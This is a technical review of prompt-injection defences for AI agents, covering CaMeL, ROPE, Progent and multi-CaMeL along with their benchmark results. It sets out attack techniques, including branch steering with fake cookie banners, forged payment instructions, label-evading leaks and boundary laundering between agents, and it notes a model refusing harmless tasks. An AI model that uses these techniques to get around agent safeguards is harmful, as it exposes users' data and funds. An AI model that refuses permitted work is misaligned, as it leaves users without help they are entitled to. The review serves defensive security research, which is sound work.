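Policies add a second guarantee, about where data may go, but it depends on correct rules and labels. Without policies, CaMeL would keep to its plan and still send Bob's document to the attacker. People have to write and update the rules, which is one reason Debenedetti and colleagues say prompt injection isn't fully solved. Labels can also be wrong. For example, Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely.

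The mathematical proofs support only narrow guarantees. Costa and colleagues prove that their method can stop secret data from flowing directly to places an attacker can see, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that this proof covers only one agent loop and that CaMeL has no comparable proof. They also found ways for private data to get past CaMeL's tracking.

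### Why this differs from a team of agents

The planner and the reader can be the same model. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o for both, and Peters-Gill and colleagues used GPT-5.2. The weaknesses the planner and reader share do not affect control-flow integrity, because the untrusted text never reaches the planner.

Garby and colleagues go further and isolate untrusted content with a single model. In their programming language, a program can make a temporary copy of a conversation, have the model read a document there, and then discard the copy, keeping only the answer and a label showing where it came from. An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The important separation is therefore between contexts with different rights, regardless of how many models are used.

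Even without dangerous tools, an ordinary sub-agent has much more influence than a quarantined reader. The sub-agent can report a problem, recommend the next step or ask for another agent's help, and the orchestrator reads all this before deciding what to do. A quarantined reader can only return a value, which the software stores or checks.

Costa and colleagues came close to testing this difference when they compared FIDES, which could read the contents of variables, with a simpler planner that could refer to variables but never read their contents. With the policies off for both, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and none against the simpler planner. (AgentDojo had counted 12 successes against the simpler planner, all in the travel tasks, but the researchers rejected these on inspection.) The simpler planner also completed fewer tasks, 47% compared with 61%. The two systems differed in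 other ways too, since only FIDES had a separate reader, but the result fits the theory that the danger comes from letting the planner read untrusted text.

Adding an ordinary sub-agent therefore gives the orchestrator another report to read, which could carry an attacker's request. A planner with more quarantined readers has to handle more values that might be false, but it still reads no untrusted text. If the planner hands part of the task to an agent with its own planner, this protection holds only if the software also keeps untrusted values out of the instructions the second planner receives.

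## What separation costs and which attacks remain

With a strict planner, planted text can't add an action to the plan, which no filter or training method can guarantee. Supporters of separation often call it the strongest defence available, which can mean that it gives the strongest guarantee, lets through the fewest attacks in tests, or offers the best trade-off between security and useful work. The trade-off matters most to anyone who has to run an agent, because an agent that does nothing would block every attack. The evidence is good for the guarantee, mixed for the attack rate and fairly poor for the trade-off, except on tasks with predictable steps.

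### Attacks that stay inside the plan

An attacker can change the values that go into a plan without changing the plan itself, as in the earlier example of Bob's document. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measures how often this works on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Some of the planted data imitated the markers that separate pieces of data, so that a model would mistake the attacker's value for the real one.

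These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL with its security policies off. Turning the policies on lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because of a software fault. When the quarantined reader extracted a value from a tool's result, CaMeL lost the label marking the value as untrusted, so the policies let it through. A stricter mode, which also tracks how data influences the program's choices, stopped every attack. Separation alone stopped about half of the attacks that worked on the undefended agent, and stopping the rest depended on accurate labels.

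Branches in the plan give attackers another opening. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program with branches for what might appear there. A quarantined vision model answers the program's questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible.

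The researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already had a routine for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's website. They call this branch steering. The attack didn't break control-flow integrity, because the system took only actions that the planner had written.

A policy can check an email's recipient, but a click is only a pair of screen coordinates, which don't show what the click will do. The researchers tried two extra checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code exposed the fake banner in one advertising format but not in another. Having a second model review the vision model's answer failed against adverts with subtly altered pixels, even when the second model was so strict that it raised many false alarms.

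The attacker in these tests knew the user's task and could roughly predict the plan, while someone buying advertising space often couldn't. But most browsing plans must handle cookie banners, so the branch for them is easy to guess. Steering a bank transfer would be harder, because the attacker would have to deceive the vision model several times in a coordinated way.

Some users ask the agent to follow instructions stored in a file, as one of AgentDojo's banking tasks does. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL without policies on this task, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. Because the plan contained every tool, anyone who could edit the file could choose which ones the agent called. Control-flow integrity still held formally, but it no longer protected the user.

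In a similar task, the agent has to pay a bill by following instructions in a text file, and the attacker replaces those instructions with a different payment request. Provenance can't separate the real request from the forged one because both come from the same file. Garby and colleagues note that the few successful attacks on several independently built systems were mostly of this kind, or came from a quirk in how AgentDojo scores quoted hotel reviews. They see these cases as the limit of any defence based on where data comes from. A person or a model would have to judge whether the payment makes sense.

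### Leaks that the interpreter misses

CaMeL's labels are also meant to keep private data from reaching outsiders. Garby and colleagues found several ways around them. One adapts a problem known since the 1970s, which is that a program can reveal a secret through an instruction it doesn't run.

Suppose a program must not reveal to an outsider whether a bank balance is above a threshold. It starts with two variables, `flag` and `rich`, both set to "yes" and labelled public.

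| Instruction | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the threshold, set `flag` to "no" | `flag` becomes "no" and secret | Nothing happens |
| If `flag` is "yes", set `rich` to "no" | Nothing happens | `rich` becomes "no" and stays public |
| If `rich` is "yes", email the outsider | The email goes out | No email |

CaMeL labels a variable secret only when an instruction that depends on a secret actually changes it. `rich` therefore ends up with the right answer and a public label in both cases, so the policy allows the email.

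An outside attacker can't write such a program, because only the planner writes code and it never reads the attacker's text. The planner would have to produce the pattern on its own. A simpler fault is probably more dangerous in practice. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treated the value as trusted. Any plan that composes a message might insert a value this way.

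Retries can also leak information. If a program fails, CaMeL has the planner write a new one, and the code that manages these attempts runs outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks what each failure reveals. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit. Twenty bits could reveal a balance of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar. Error messages from failed attempts also go back to the planner. CaMeL censors them, but there is no formal guarantee that this removes everything an attacker could use.

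Better engineering can close most of these gaps. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that practises in an artificial environment until its program works, and only then runs it on real data. They also proved, with computer-checked proofs, that their interpreter tracks secrets correctly, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. No comparable fix exists for the forged payment request, because the software handles it exactly as the user asked.

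### What the security policies cost

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with and without its policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They attempted each task three times and used nine different attacks per task.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
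| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Across both models, the policies eliminated five successful attacks in 622 attempts and cut completed tasks from 66 to 36. However, the benchmark barely tests the policies. In 97 of its 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that would not normally appear in the user's plan, so the planner's isolation is usually enough to stop the attack. The policies are meant to stop attacks that alter data, which succeeded far more often when researchers tested those attacks specifically.

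The figures are also imprecise. With only 16 different tasks, the 95% confidence interval for CaMeL's 37.5% completion rate with policies runs from about 11% to 64%. Each configuration should have had 432 attacked runs, but many didn't finish.

Still, the loss is much larger than the fall from 84% to 77% in the original CaMeL paper, and it isn't unique to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a system that enforces similar rules through a programming language's type checker. TypeGuard completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 with policies.

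In ordinary use, the system could ask the user to approve a blocked action, so that some of these tasks could finish. But Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue and give the attacker a chance to deceive the user.

### Planning before seeing the data

A strict planner fails some tasks even without policies, because it has to commit to a program before any data has been read. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests this with 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each requires the agent to adapt, for example by fetching a one-time passcode from an email. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of security because it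 completed no tasks.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, also found that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks, using a partly different set of models. Their classification of the tasks suggests that separation doesn't have to produce such a poor result. In 22 of the 60 tasks, the user's request names the action and all its details. In another 30, the agent has to look up a detail, and in only 8 does the choice of action depend on the data. A planner that anticipated obstacles such as the passcode could probably finish some of the 52 tasks in the first two groups. The result therefore reflects how CaMeL plans as well as what it hides from the planner.

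Hiding data can also cause new errors, even without an attacker. Ma and colleagues describe a test of PFI, a design that masks untrusted content, in which the user asked PFI to send some SSH keys to Alice, whose address was in the inbox. The planner couldn't see the address, so it invented one and sent the keys there. In another test, the planner chose the wrong masked address and sent Lily's summary to the user instead.

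Separation also costs money. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Joining several protected agents adds to the cost.

### The forty-case comparison

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with other defences on a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. It paired each of AgentDojo's 40 office tasks with a randomly chosen attack. Without any defence, the model completed every task and resisted every attack.

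Another model then rewrote the cases to make the attacks more subtle. Each new attack took effect only under a certain condition, stayed on the user's topic, and tried to change the content of an action or answer instead of adding an action. These attacks succeeded against the undefended model in 7 of 40 cases.

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
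| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading and applies policies | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| PromptArmor | A language model removes instructions from incoming data | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| DeBERTa detector | A small classifier looks for injections | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The difference between one successful attack and three could easily be due to chance, so this test doesn't show that CaMeL is safer than PromptArmor. But PromptArmor completed 36 tasks and CaMeL only 11, a difference far too large to be due to chance, so PromptArmor clearly offered the better trade-off on these tasks.

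This comparison puts CaMeL at a disadvantage because it uses attacks that change only content, which isolating the planner does least to stop. Chang and colleagues also did not adapt the attacks to each defence, which probably makes PromptArmor look more effective than it is.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Their automated attacks generated candidate texts, scored them against the defended system, and kept and revised the most promising ones. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the twelve had previously reported attack success rates near zero.

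Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so the model can tell trusted text from untrusted. The success rate of attacks against it rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action again, the data probably contains an injection. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this method and 95% when the attacker did and wrote planted text that was harmless whenever the agent was only summarising.

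The attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack, including plenty of computing power and, when they attacked filters, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But a serious attacker could practise on a copy of a commercial product.

Neither CaMeL nor PromptArmor was among the twelve. PromptArmor relies on a model to recognise injections, as the broken filters did, so its 7.5% would probably rise against an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker couldn't make CaMeL's planner add an action, but could find more convincing false data. CaMeL's guarantee is most valuable against adaptive attackers, and ordinary benchmark scores don't measure that.

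### How far training has come

The public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* is better evidence of newer models' trained resistance. Its overall success rates understate how often agents did something harmful, because in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the most robust models did so in 1% to 3%.

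Participants found successful attacks at a fairly steady rate throughout. They broke even the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios. More capable models are not reliably more resistant, because robustness depended more on the developer's training methods than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

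Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with a hundred would have been about 99%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others.

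More recent models do better on standard attacks. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, passed all 40 original cases, but it failed seven times on the rewritten ones, which suggests that part of this progress is specific to familiar attacks.

### Restricting actions without hiding data

Privilege policies are a compromise in which the agent reads everything, but software checks its tool calls against rules for the current task. In Progent, a language model writes these rules from the user's request and can revise them as results arrive, so untrusted text can influence the rules.

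Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this with planted text that presented the malicious action as a routine, authorised step. They ran part of AgentDojo three times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. Their adaptive attack succeeded less often, at 2.6%. Progent also reduced task completion under the standard attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

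This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. The researchers used a single handwritten template, and its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. Ma and colleagues used an automated attacker that kept revising its text, and it succeeded more than 12% of the time against Progent on two of three models. DRIFT compares the agent's actions with a plan made in advance and has a model judge deviations. It did worse on Qwen3-235B, where the attack success rate rose from 7.1% to 28.5%.

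Ma and colleagues propose a defence called ROPE, which lets the agent read any text but keeps untrusted text away from the rules that limit its actions. A model that sees only trusted information writes these rules, which specify the sources that may supply each sensitive detail, such as a payment's recipient. Permitted sources might include the request itself, the user's own records or an authenticated sender whom the user named. The agent can change its plan as it reads, but ordinary software blocks a tool call if a protected detail doesn't appear in a permitted source.

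On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, 18.3% for DRIFT and 6.7% for Progent. Standard attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against ROPE, compared with 49.6% without a defence, and adaptive attacks on ROPE were hardly more successful. These results come from ROPE's developers and mostly from older models, but of the defences compared here, ROPE has the best measured trade-off between security and task completion for tasks that require replanning.

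ROPE's guarantee is narrower than that of a strict planner. An injection can still make the agent take an action nobody requested, as long as the protected details come from permitted sources. Of the 51 standard attacks that succeeded across all the tests, 23 did their damage in the agent's answer to the user and 21 in the content of messages to legitimate recipients. In the other seven, the user had allowed a sensitive detail to come from a source that the attacker could write to.

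ROPE also fails some legitimate tasks for the same reason that it stops attacks. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the supplier's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because it had no way to tell a real account number from a forged one.

### Recovering the lost work

Supporters of strict separation can reply that planners are improving. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, the choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of model operating the screen. Three very different screen models solved between 65% and 68% of the same 60 tasks, given five attempts at each. Among nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 ranked first with 12 solved and Grok-4 second with 10. Weaker planners left out fallback branches for unexpected screens.

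But a better planner still can't take actions that a policy forbids. In the banking reruns, CaMeL with policies completed 18 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2 and the same number with MiMo-v2.5. GPT-5.6-Luna completed all 40 original office tasks on its own but only 11 of the rewritten ones inside CaMeL. As models get stronger, they may improve more without restrictions than with them, in which case separation would reduce task completion by a larger amount.

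Relaxing the restrictions in specific places may help more, as typed outputs did for the shopping and scheduling agents. Labels can also apply to individual fields instead of whole documents. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) sets up CaMeL this way, so a recipient or an amount can come from a trusted field even if the rest of the result is untrusted. Someone then has to decide which fields to trust, and the researchers wrote the policies for their own benchmark.

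Randori lets the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data in its program before any of that data arrives. With this option, the number of banking attempts it completed rose from 30 to 36 out of 48 on Qwen3.7-plus, and from 26 to 31 on MiMo-v2.5. Garby and colleagues present Randori as roughly twice as useful as CaMeL with policies on, but Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may explain some of the difference. The two attacks that got past Randori both involved the forged payment request.

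### Separation for computer use

Planning in advance is hard for agents that operate a screen, because they normally look at the screen before every action. Foerster and colleagues made it work by having the planner write out many possibilities. Their plans average 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. At each step, the program uses the vision model to identify what is on the screen, checks the result against the plan and only then acts. The system solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with this method, compared with 11 without it.

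The headline results are more flattering than they look. The paper reports that the system retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. This means that it solved 62 of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without separation, but with five attempts at each. On a single attempt, it solved 31, or 28%. (This leaves out any tasks that only the separated system could solve.)

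The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model. That figure appears to compare three attempts with one, and it includes 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. On the other 339 tasks, with one attempt each, the separated system solved 51 and the ordinary agent about 60.

Extra attempts help in practice only if something can identify the plan that will work, because on a real computer a failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a file. The researchers suggest generating several plans in parallel and choosing one, but they haven't built the component that chooses. They also left out security policies, so the system remains open to branch steering, and these results show the performance lost by protecting the control flow alone.

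## Why individually protected agents can form an unprotected system

A company could protect a team of agents by running CaMeL inside each one, so that every agent has its own privileged planner and quarantined reader. Untrusted text then can't add an action to any single agent's plan, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found through testing in October 2026 that it can still add one to the team's plan. Text that one agent has safely handled as data can reach the next agent as part of its instructions, and CaMeL doesn't protect an agent from its own instructions.

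### A leak between three protected agents

In the demonstration, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The orchestrator can call a database agent, which runs queries, and a notification agent, which sends emails and Slack messages. All three agents run CaMeL without security policies, and GPT-5.2 serves as both planner and reader in each. The attacker has planted a database entry containing an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

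The orchestrator's planner sees only the user's request, and writes a program with three steps:

1. Ask the database agent for the applicants' information and store the answer.
2. Have the quarantined reader summarise the answer.
3. Ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie, with the text of the summary inserted into the request.

The database agent's planner receives only the orchestrator's request and writes a single query. The result includes the planted entry, but it returns to the orchestrator as a stored value that no planner has read. The problem starts in step 3, when the software inserts the summary into the notification agent's request. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner reads the whole request, including any of the attacker's text that remains in the summary.

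| Agent | What its planner reads | Plan with an honest database | Plan with the planted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request | Query, summarise, notify | The same |
| Database agent | A request for the applicants' information | One query | The same |
| Notification agent | A request with the summary inserted | One Slack message to Julie | The Slack message and an email to the attacker |

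Each agent followed its own rules. The orchestrator treats the notification agent as a tool, but the notification agent treats the argument it receives as the trusted request from which it should plan. CaMeL lets a program put untrusted values into a tool's arguments, which is necessary for tasks such as filling in the body of an email. CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent assumes that the user's request contains no text from an attacker, which is false for the notification agent. Willison had worried about outsiders tricking a user into pasting untrusted text into a request, but here the orchestrator's program pastes it.

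The attack also didn't need to fool the orchestrator. In the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, the orchestrator chose a dangerous agent because it read a fake error message. Here, the orchestrator's planner read nothing untrusted and called the same agents in the same order as it would have with an honest database, so making it better at spotting attacks would not have helped.

Security policies on the notification agent might not have caught the email either. Its planner copied the applicants' details from the request into its program as ordinary text, without the labels showing where they came from or who could read them. The labels were still present one step earlier, when the orchestrator called the agent, but a rule blocking database text at that point would also have blocked the legitimate summary.

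Protecting each agent still stops attacks that must change the plan of the agent reading the planted text. The OMNI-LEAK attack, which works only if the database agent adds a query of the private table, failed in all five trials.

### The formal claim

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem goes beyond one badly written request. Their proof covers teams arranged as a tree, where the user talks only to the root agent, every other agent has exactly one parent, and a parent calls its child agents the way it calls tools. The team has control-flow integrity if trusted information alone, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, fixes a program that determines which tools run, and in what order, for any results the tools might return.

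The proof needs an assumption about how flexible the agents are, which the researchers call expressivity. It has two parts, and in both of them a child agent counts as one of its parent's tools:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent use the tool and return the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some request makes the agent use the first tool with given arguments and then call the second with arguments that depend on the result. The two tools can be the same one.

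The claim is that a team of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data, even if each agent has that integrity individually.

The proof starts with an agent that has such a tool. In a tree with two or more agents, this agent must have a parent or a child.

If an agent has a child agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will make it use the tool and then send the child an instruction that depends on the result. The child plans from that instruction, so its plan depends on untrusted data. For example, an orchestrator might read the mail itself and then ask a calendar agent to arrange whatever the latest message proposes.

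If an agent protected by CaMeL has a parent, the parent can ask it to use a tool and return the result, then call it again with an instruction that depends on that result. For example, an orchestrator might ask a database agent for an applicant's record, then ask the same agent for details of the referee named in the record. On the second call, the database agent's planner reads the referee's name, which CaMeL had kept from it on the first call.

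In the demonstration, the text took a slightly different route, from the database agent to the notification agent through the parent they share. The proof doesn't use this route because a team may have only two agents, and two are enough.

### Some requests, not most

The claim is that at least one request breaks the system's control-flow integrity, so such requests could be rare. If users only ask questions that the database agent can answer in one call, the weakness may never matter. But an attacker can plant text and wait for an honest user to ask for something that passes one agent's result to another, which is a large part of what an orchestrator is for.

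The proof also assumes that if the planner's instruction contains untrusted text, the plan depends on that text. In practice, a well-trained planner may ignore the attacker's part of the instruction, so the system can lose its guarantee without being hijacked. Its safety then depends on how well the model resists injection.

The expressivity assumption is reasonable for general-purpose assistants, but a builder can avoid the problem by making the lower parts of the system less flexible. If ordinary software sent the Slack messages and accepted only a recipient and a text, no planner would read any instructions in the summary.

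### Other ways that safe parts combine badly

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had already argued that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a very general version with a simple construction. Agent A1 only sends the number 1 to another agent, and A2 only sends 2. Agent B1 does something dangerous if it receives a 1, and B2 does if it receives a 2. Otherwise B1 and B2 do nothing, so all four agents are safe on their own.

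Suppose someone wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, so all four must be on the list. But then A1 and B1 would both be on the list even though they are a dangerous pair, so no such list can exist.

This result uses an abstract notion of danger and a contrived agent, B1, that waits for a signal, so it does not directly show how often prompt injection succeeds. It does show that certifying each agent separately does not guarantee that every combination of them is safe. Rules about what agents may send one another could still provide that guarantee.

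Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, looked for similar gaps in the protocols that connect real agents. They modelled eight combinations of five protocols and used a model checker, software that searches for a sequence of events that breaks a given rule. The model checker found a way to break 30 of the 43 security requirements they set.

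One of the combinations joins MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools, with A2A, which lets agents delegate to one another. In the model, unfiltered tool output enters the coordinating agent, and an agent below it ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol assigns responsibility for the software that joins the two, and neither one's logs cover the whole path.

The figure of 30 out of 43 doesn't measure how often real systems fail. The researchers chose the requirements, some of which the protocols never promised to meet, and they checked small models rather than deployed products. The MCP and A2A example is more informative than the count because, as in the three-agent leak, data crosses into a part of the system that treats it as authority.

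### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues repair the leak by changing how a parent calls its child. They call the result multi-CaMeL. In the unrepaired system, the orchestrator sends a single piece of text, as in this simplified version of the call about Julie:

```
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

In multi-CaMeL, the call has two parts:

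```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the text in 'summary' to Julie on Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner reads only `message`. It knows that a value called `summary` exists, and it can write a program that fetches the value and passes it on:

```
text = get_variable("summary")
send_slack_message(to = "Julie", body = text)
```

The planner reads the same words whether or not someone has tampered with the database, so the planted entry can't lead it to add an email. The summary Julie receives may still contain the attacker's text or false information about the applicants.

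The parent's instructions tell it to put anything it got from a tool into `variables`. A planner might not follow this rule, so the interpreter also enforces it by blocking any call whose `message` depends on the output of any tool. This is stricter than a ban on untrusted data, because even a date from a trusted calendar must be passed as a variable.

The interpreter also keeps a value's labels when the value moves to another agent. The notification agent could then check whether Julie has permission to read the applicants' details, which it couldn't do when the details arrived as plain text.

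The argument that this restores control-flow integrity starts with the root agent, whose program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. That program can send a child only messages that contain no tool output, so the child's program also depends only on trusted information. Replacing each call to a child with the child's program, all the way down the tree, produces one large program for the whole team.

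This still allows branch steering, for example between two requests to a calendar agent that the orchestrator's program already contains.

### Tests on MultiAgentDojo

To measure the effect, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark for teams of agents. They kept the 97 tasks and 35 attacker goals but divided the tools in each of the four environments among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. For example, the office environment has separate agents for email, the calendar and files.

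The split didn't make the tasks harder on average. Without any defence, the five models they tested completed about 68% of tasks on both versions. (The paper's own averages are 71.0% and 71.7%, which don't match its results for the individual models.)

Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 949 attacked tasks for each model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

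| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

About 610 of 4,745 attacks succeeded without CaMeL, about nine succeeded with CaMeL in each agent, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. The nine or so were all cases of boundary laundering. So the weakness that the proof describes does occur in ordinary tasks, but protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all of these attacks.

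The 0.2% probably understates the danger from a competent attacker. AgentDojo's attacks were written for single agents and weren't adapted to get through a request from one protected agent to another. An attacker who knew that the notification agent would receive a summary could write text likely to survive summarising and look like part of the request.

GPT-5.5's attack success rate was 0.0% without a defence, so there is no reduction to measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also has a low rate, but it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may often have tried the attacker's task and failed.

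In one successful attack, the user asked the system to look at Dora's and Eve's websites, invite Dora to Slack, and send them both feedback. Each agent used CaMeL, but the Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator pasted the text of Dora's website, which contained an injection, into its request to the Slack agent. The Slack agent then sent the attacker's link to a third person.

In the multi-CaMeL run, which used the same task with a different injection, the Slack agent's planner never saw the text of the websites. But the orchestrator's planner wrote its compliments on both sites before any agent had opened them, so the feedback wasn't based on what the sites contained. The program also took the address for Dora's Slack invitation from her web page, so anyone who could edit the page could have had their own address invited to the company's workspace without adding a step to the plan.

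### The cost in completed tasks

The researchers measured the loss of useful work on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They left out 29 of the 141 AssetOpsBench tasks because the data those tasks needed didn't exist. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
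|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

On AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. The drops on MultiAgentDojo were larger, at about 23.5 points for CaMeL and another 8.7 for the repair. Most of the loss on both benchmarks therefore comes from CaMeL itself.

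Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss of performance from the repair as modest, noting that on AssetOpsBench the confidence intervals with and without it overlap for every model. Checking for overlap is a weak test. GPT-4.1 fell by 16 points, from 64.3% to 48.2%, and a direct comparison of the two rates suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. On MultiAgentDojo, the repair stopped about five attacks on GPT-4.1 but made it fail 13 more of the 97 harmless tasks. These numbers alone would probably not justify using the repair, but MultiAgentDojo contains few attacks of the kind it is meant to stop.

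The repair reduced performance less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by less than one point on average. Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91% with no CaMeL and 84% with either version of CaMeL. The repair lowered GPT-5.5's score on MultiAgentDojo by seven points, but with 97 tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

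Most of the failures happened because a planner had to write its program before seeing any data, which is also a problem for a single CaMeL agent. Delegation added another kind of failure: when a sub-agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates the user had asked about, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period instead. An ordinary orchestrator could have read the answer and detected the substitution, but the protected orchestrator had already written its program, so it sometimes continued with the wrong data.

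None of the tests used security policies, so the results cover only control flow. They don't show whether the labels that multi-CaMeL carries between agents would stop attacks that alter data. They also don't include the loss in performance from the policies, which Garby and colleagues found to be large for a single CaMeL agent.

### Why the interpreter matters more in a team

A single CaMeL agent without policies keeps its control-flow integrity even if its interpreter tracks data badly, because its planner never receives untrusted text. Multi-CaMeL needs accurate tracking for the same guarantee. If the interpreter does not record that a message depends on a tool's output, the next planner will treat that output as an instruction.

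Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, which has known faults. For example, it can miss a dependency when a program skips a branch because of untrusted data. This may be less serious here because it would usually let an attacker influence only which of the planner's own messages goes to the child, which control-flow integrity allows anyway. To get new words into a message this way, the attacker would need a program that built up text piece by piece from yes-or-no tests, and a planner would rarely need to write one.

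Another fault looks more dangerous. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program had inserted it into longer text. The orchestrator in the three-agent example built its request this way, so if multi-CaMeL had the same fault, it could let through the call it is meant to block. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss the skipped branches but not this problem. No attacks succeeded in their tests, perhaps because their interpreter handles the problem, or perhaps only because the planners followed their instructions and used the data channel.

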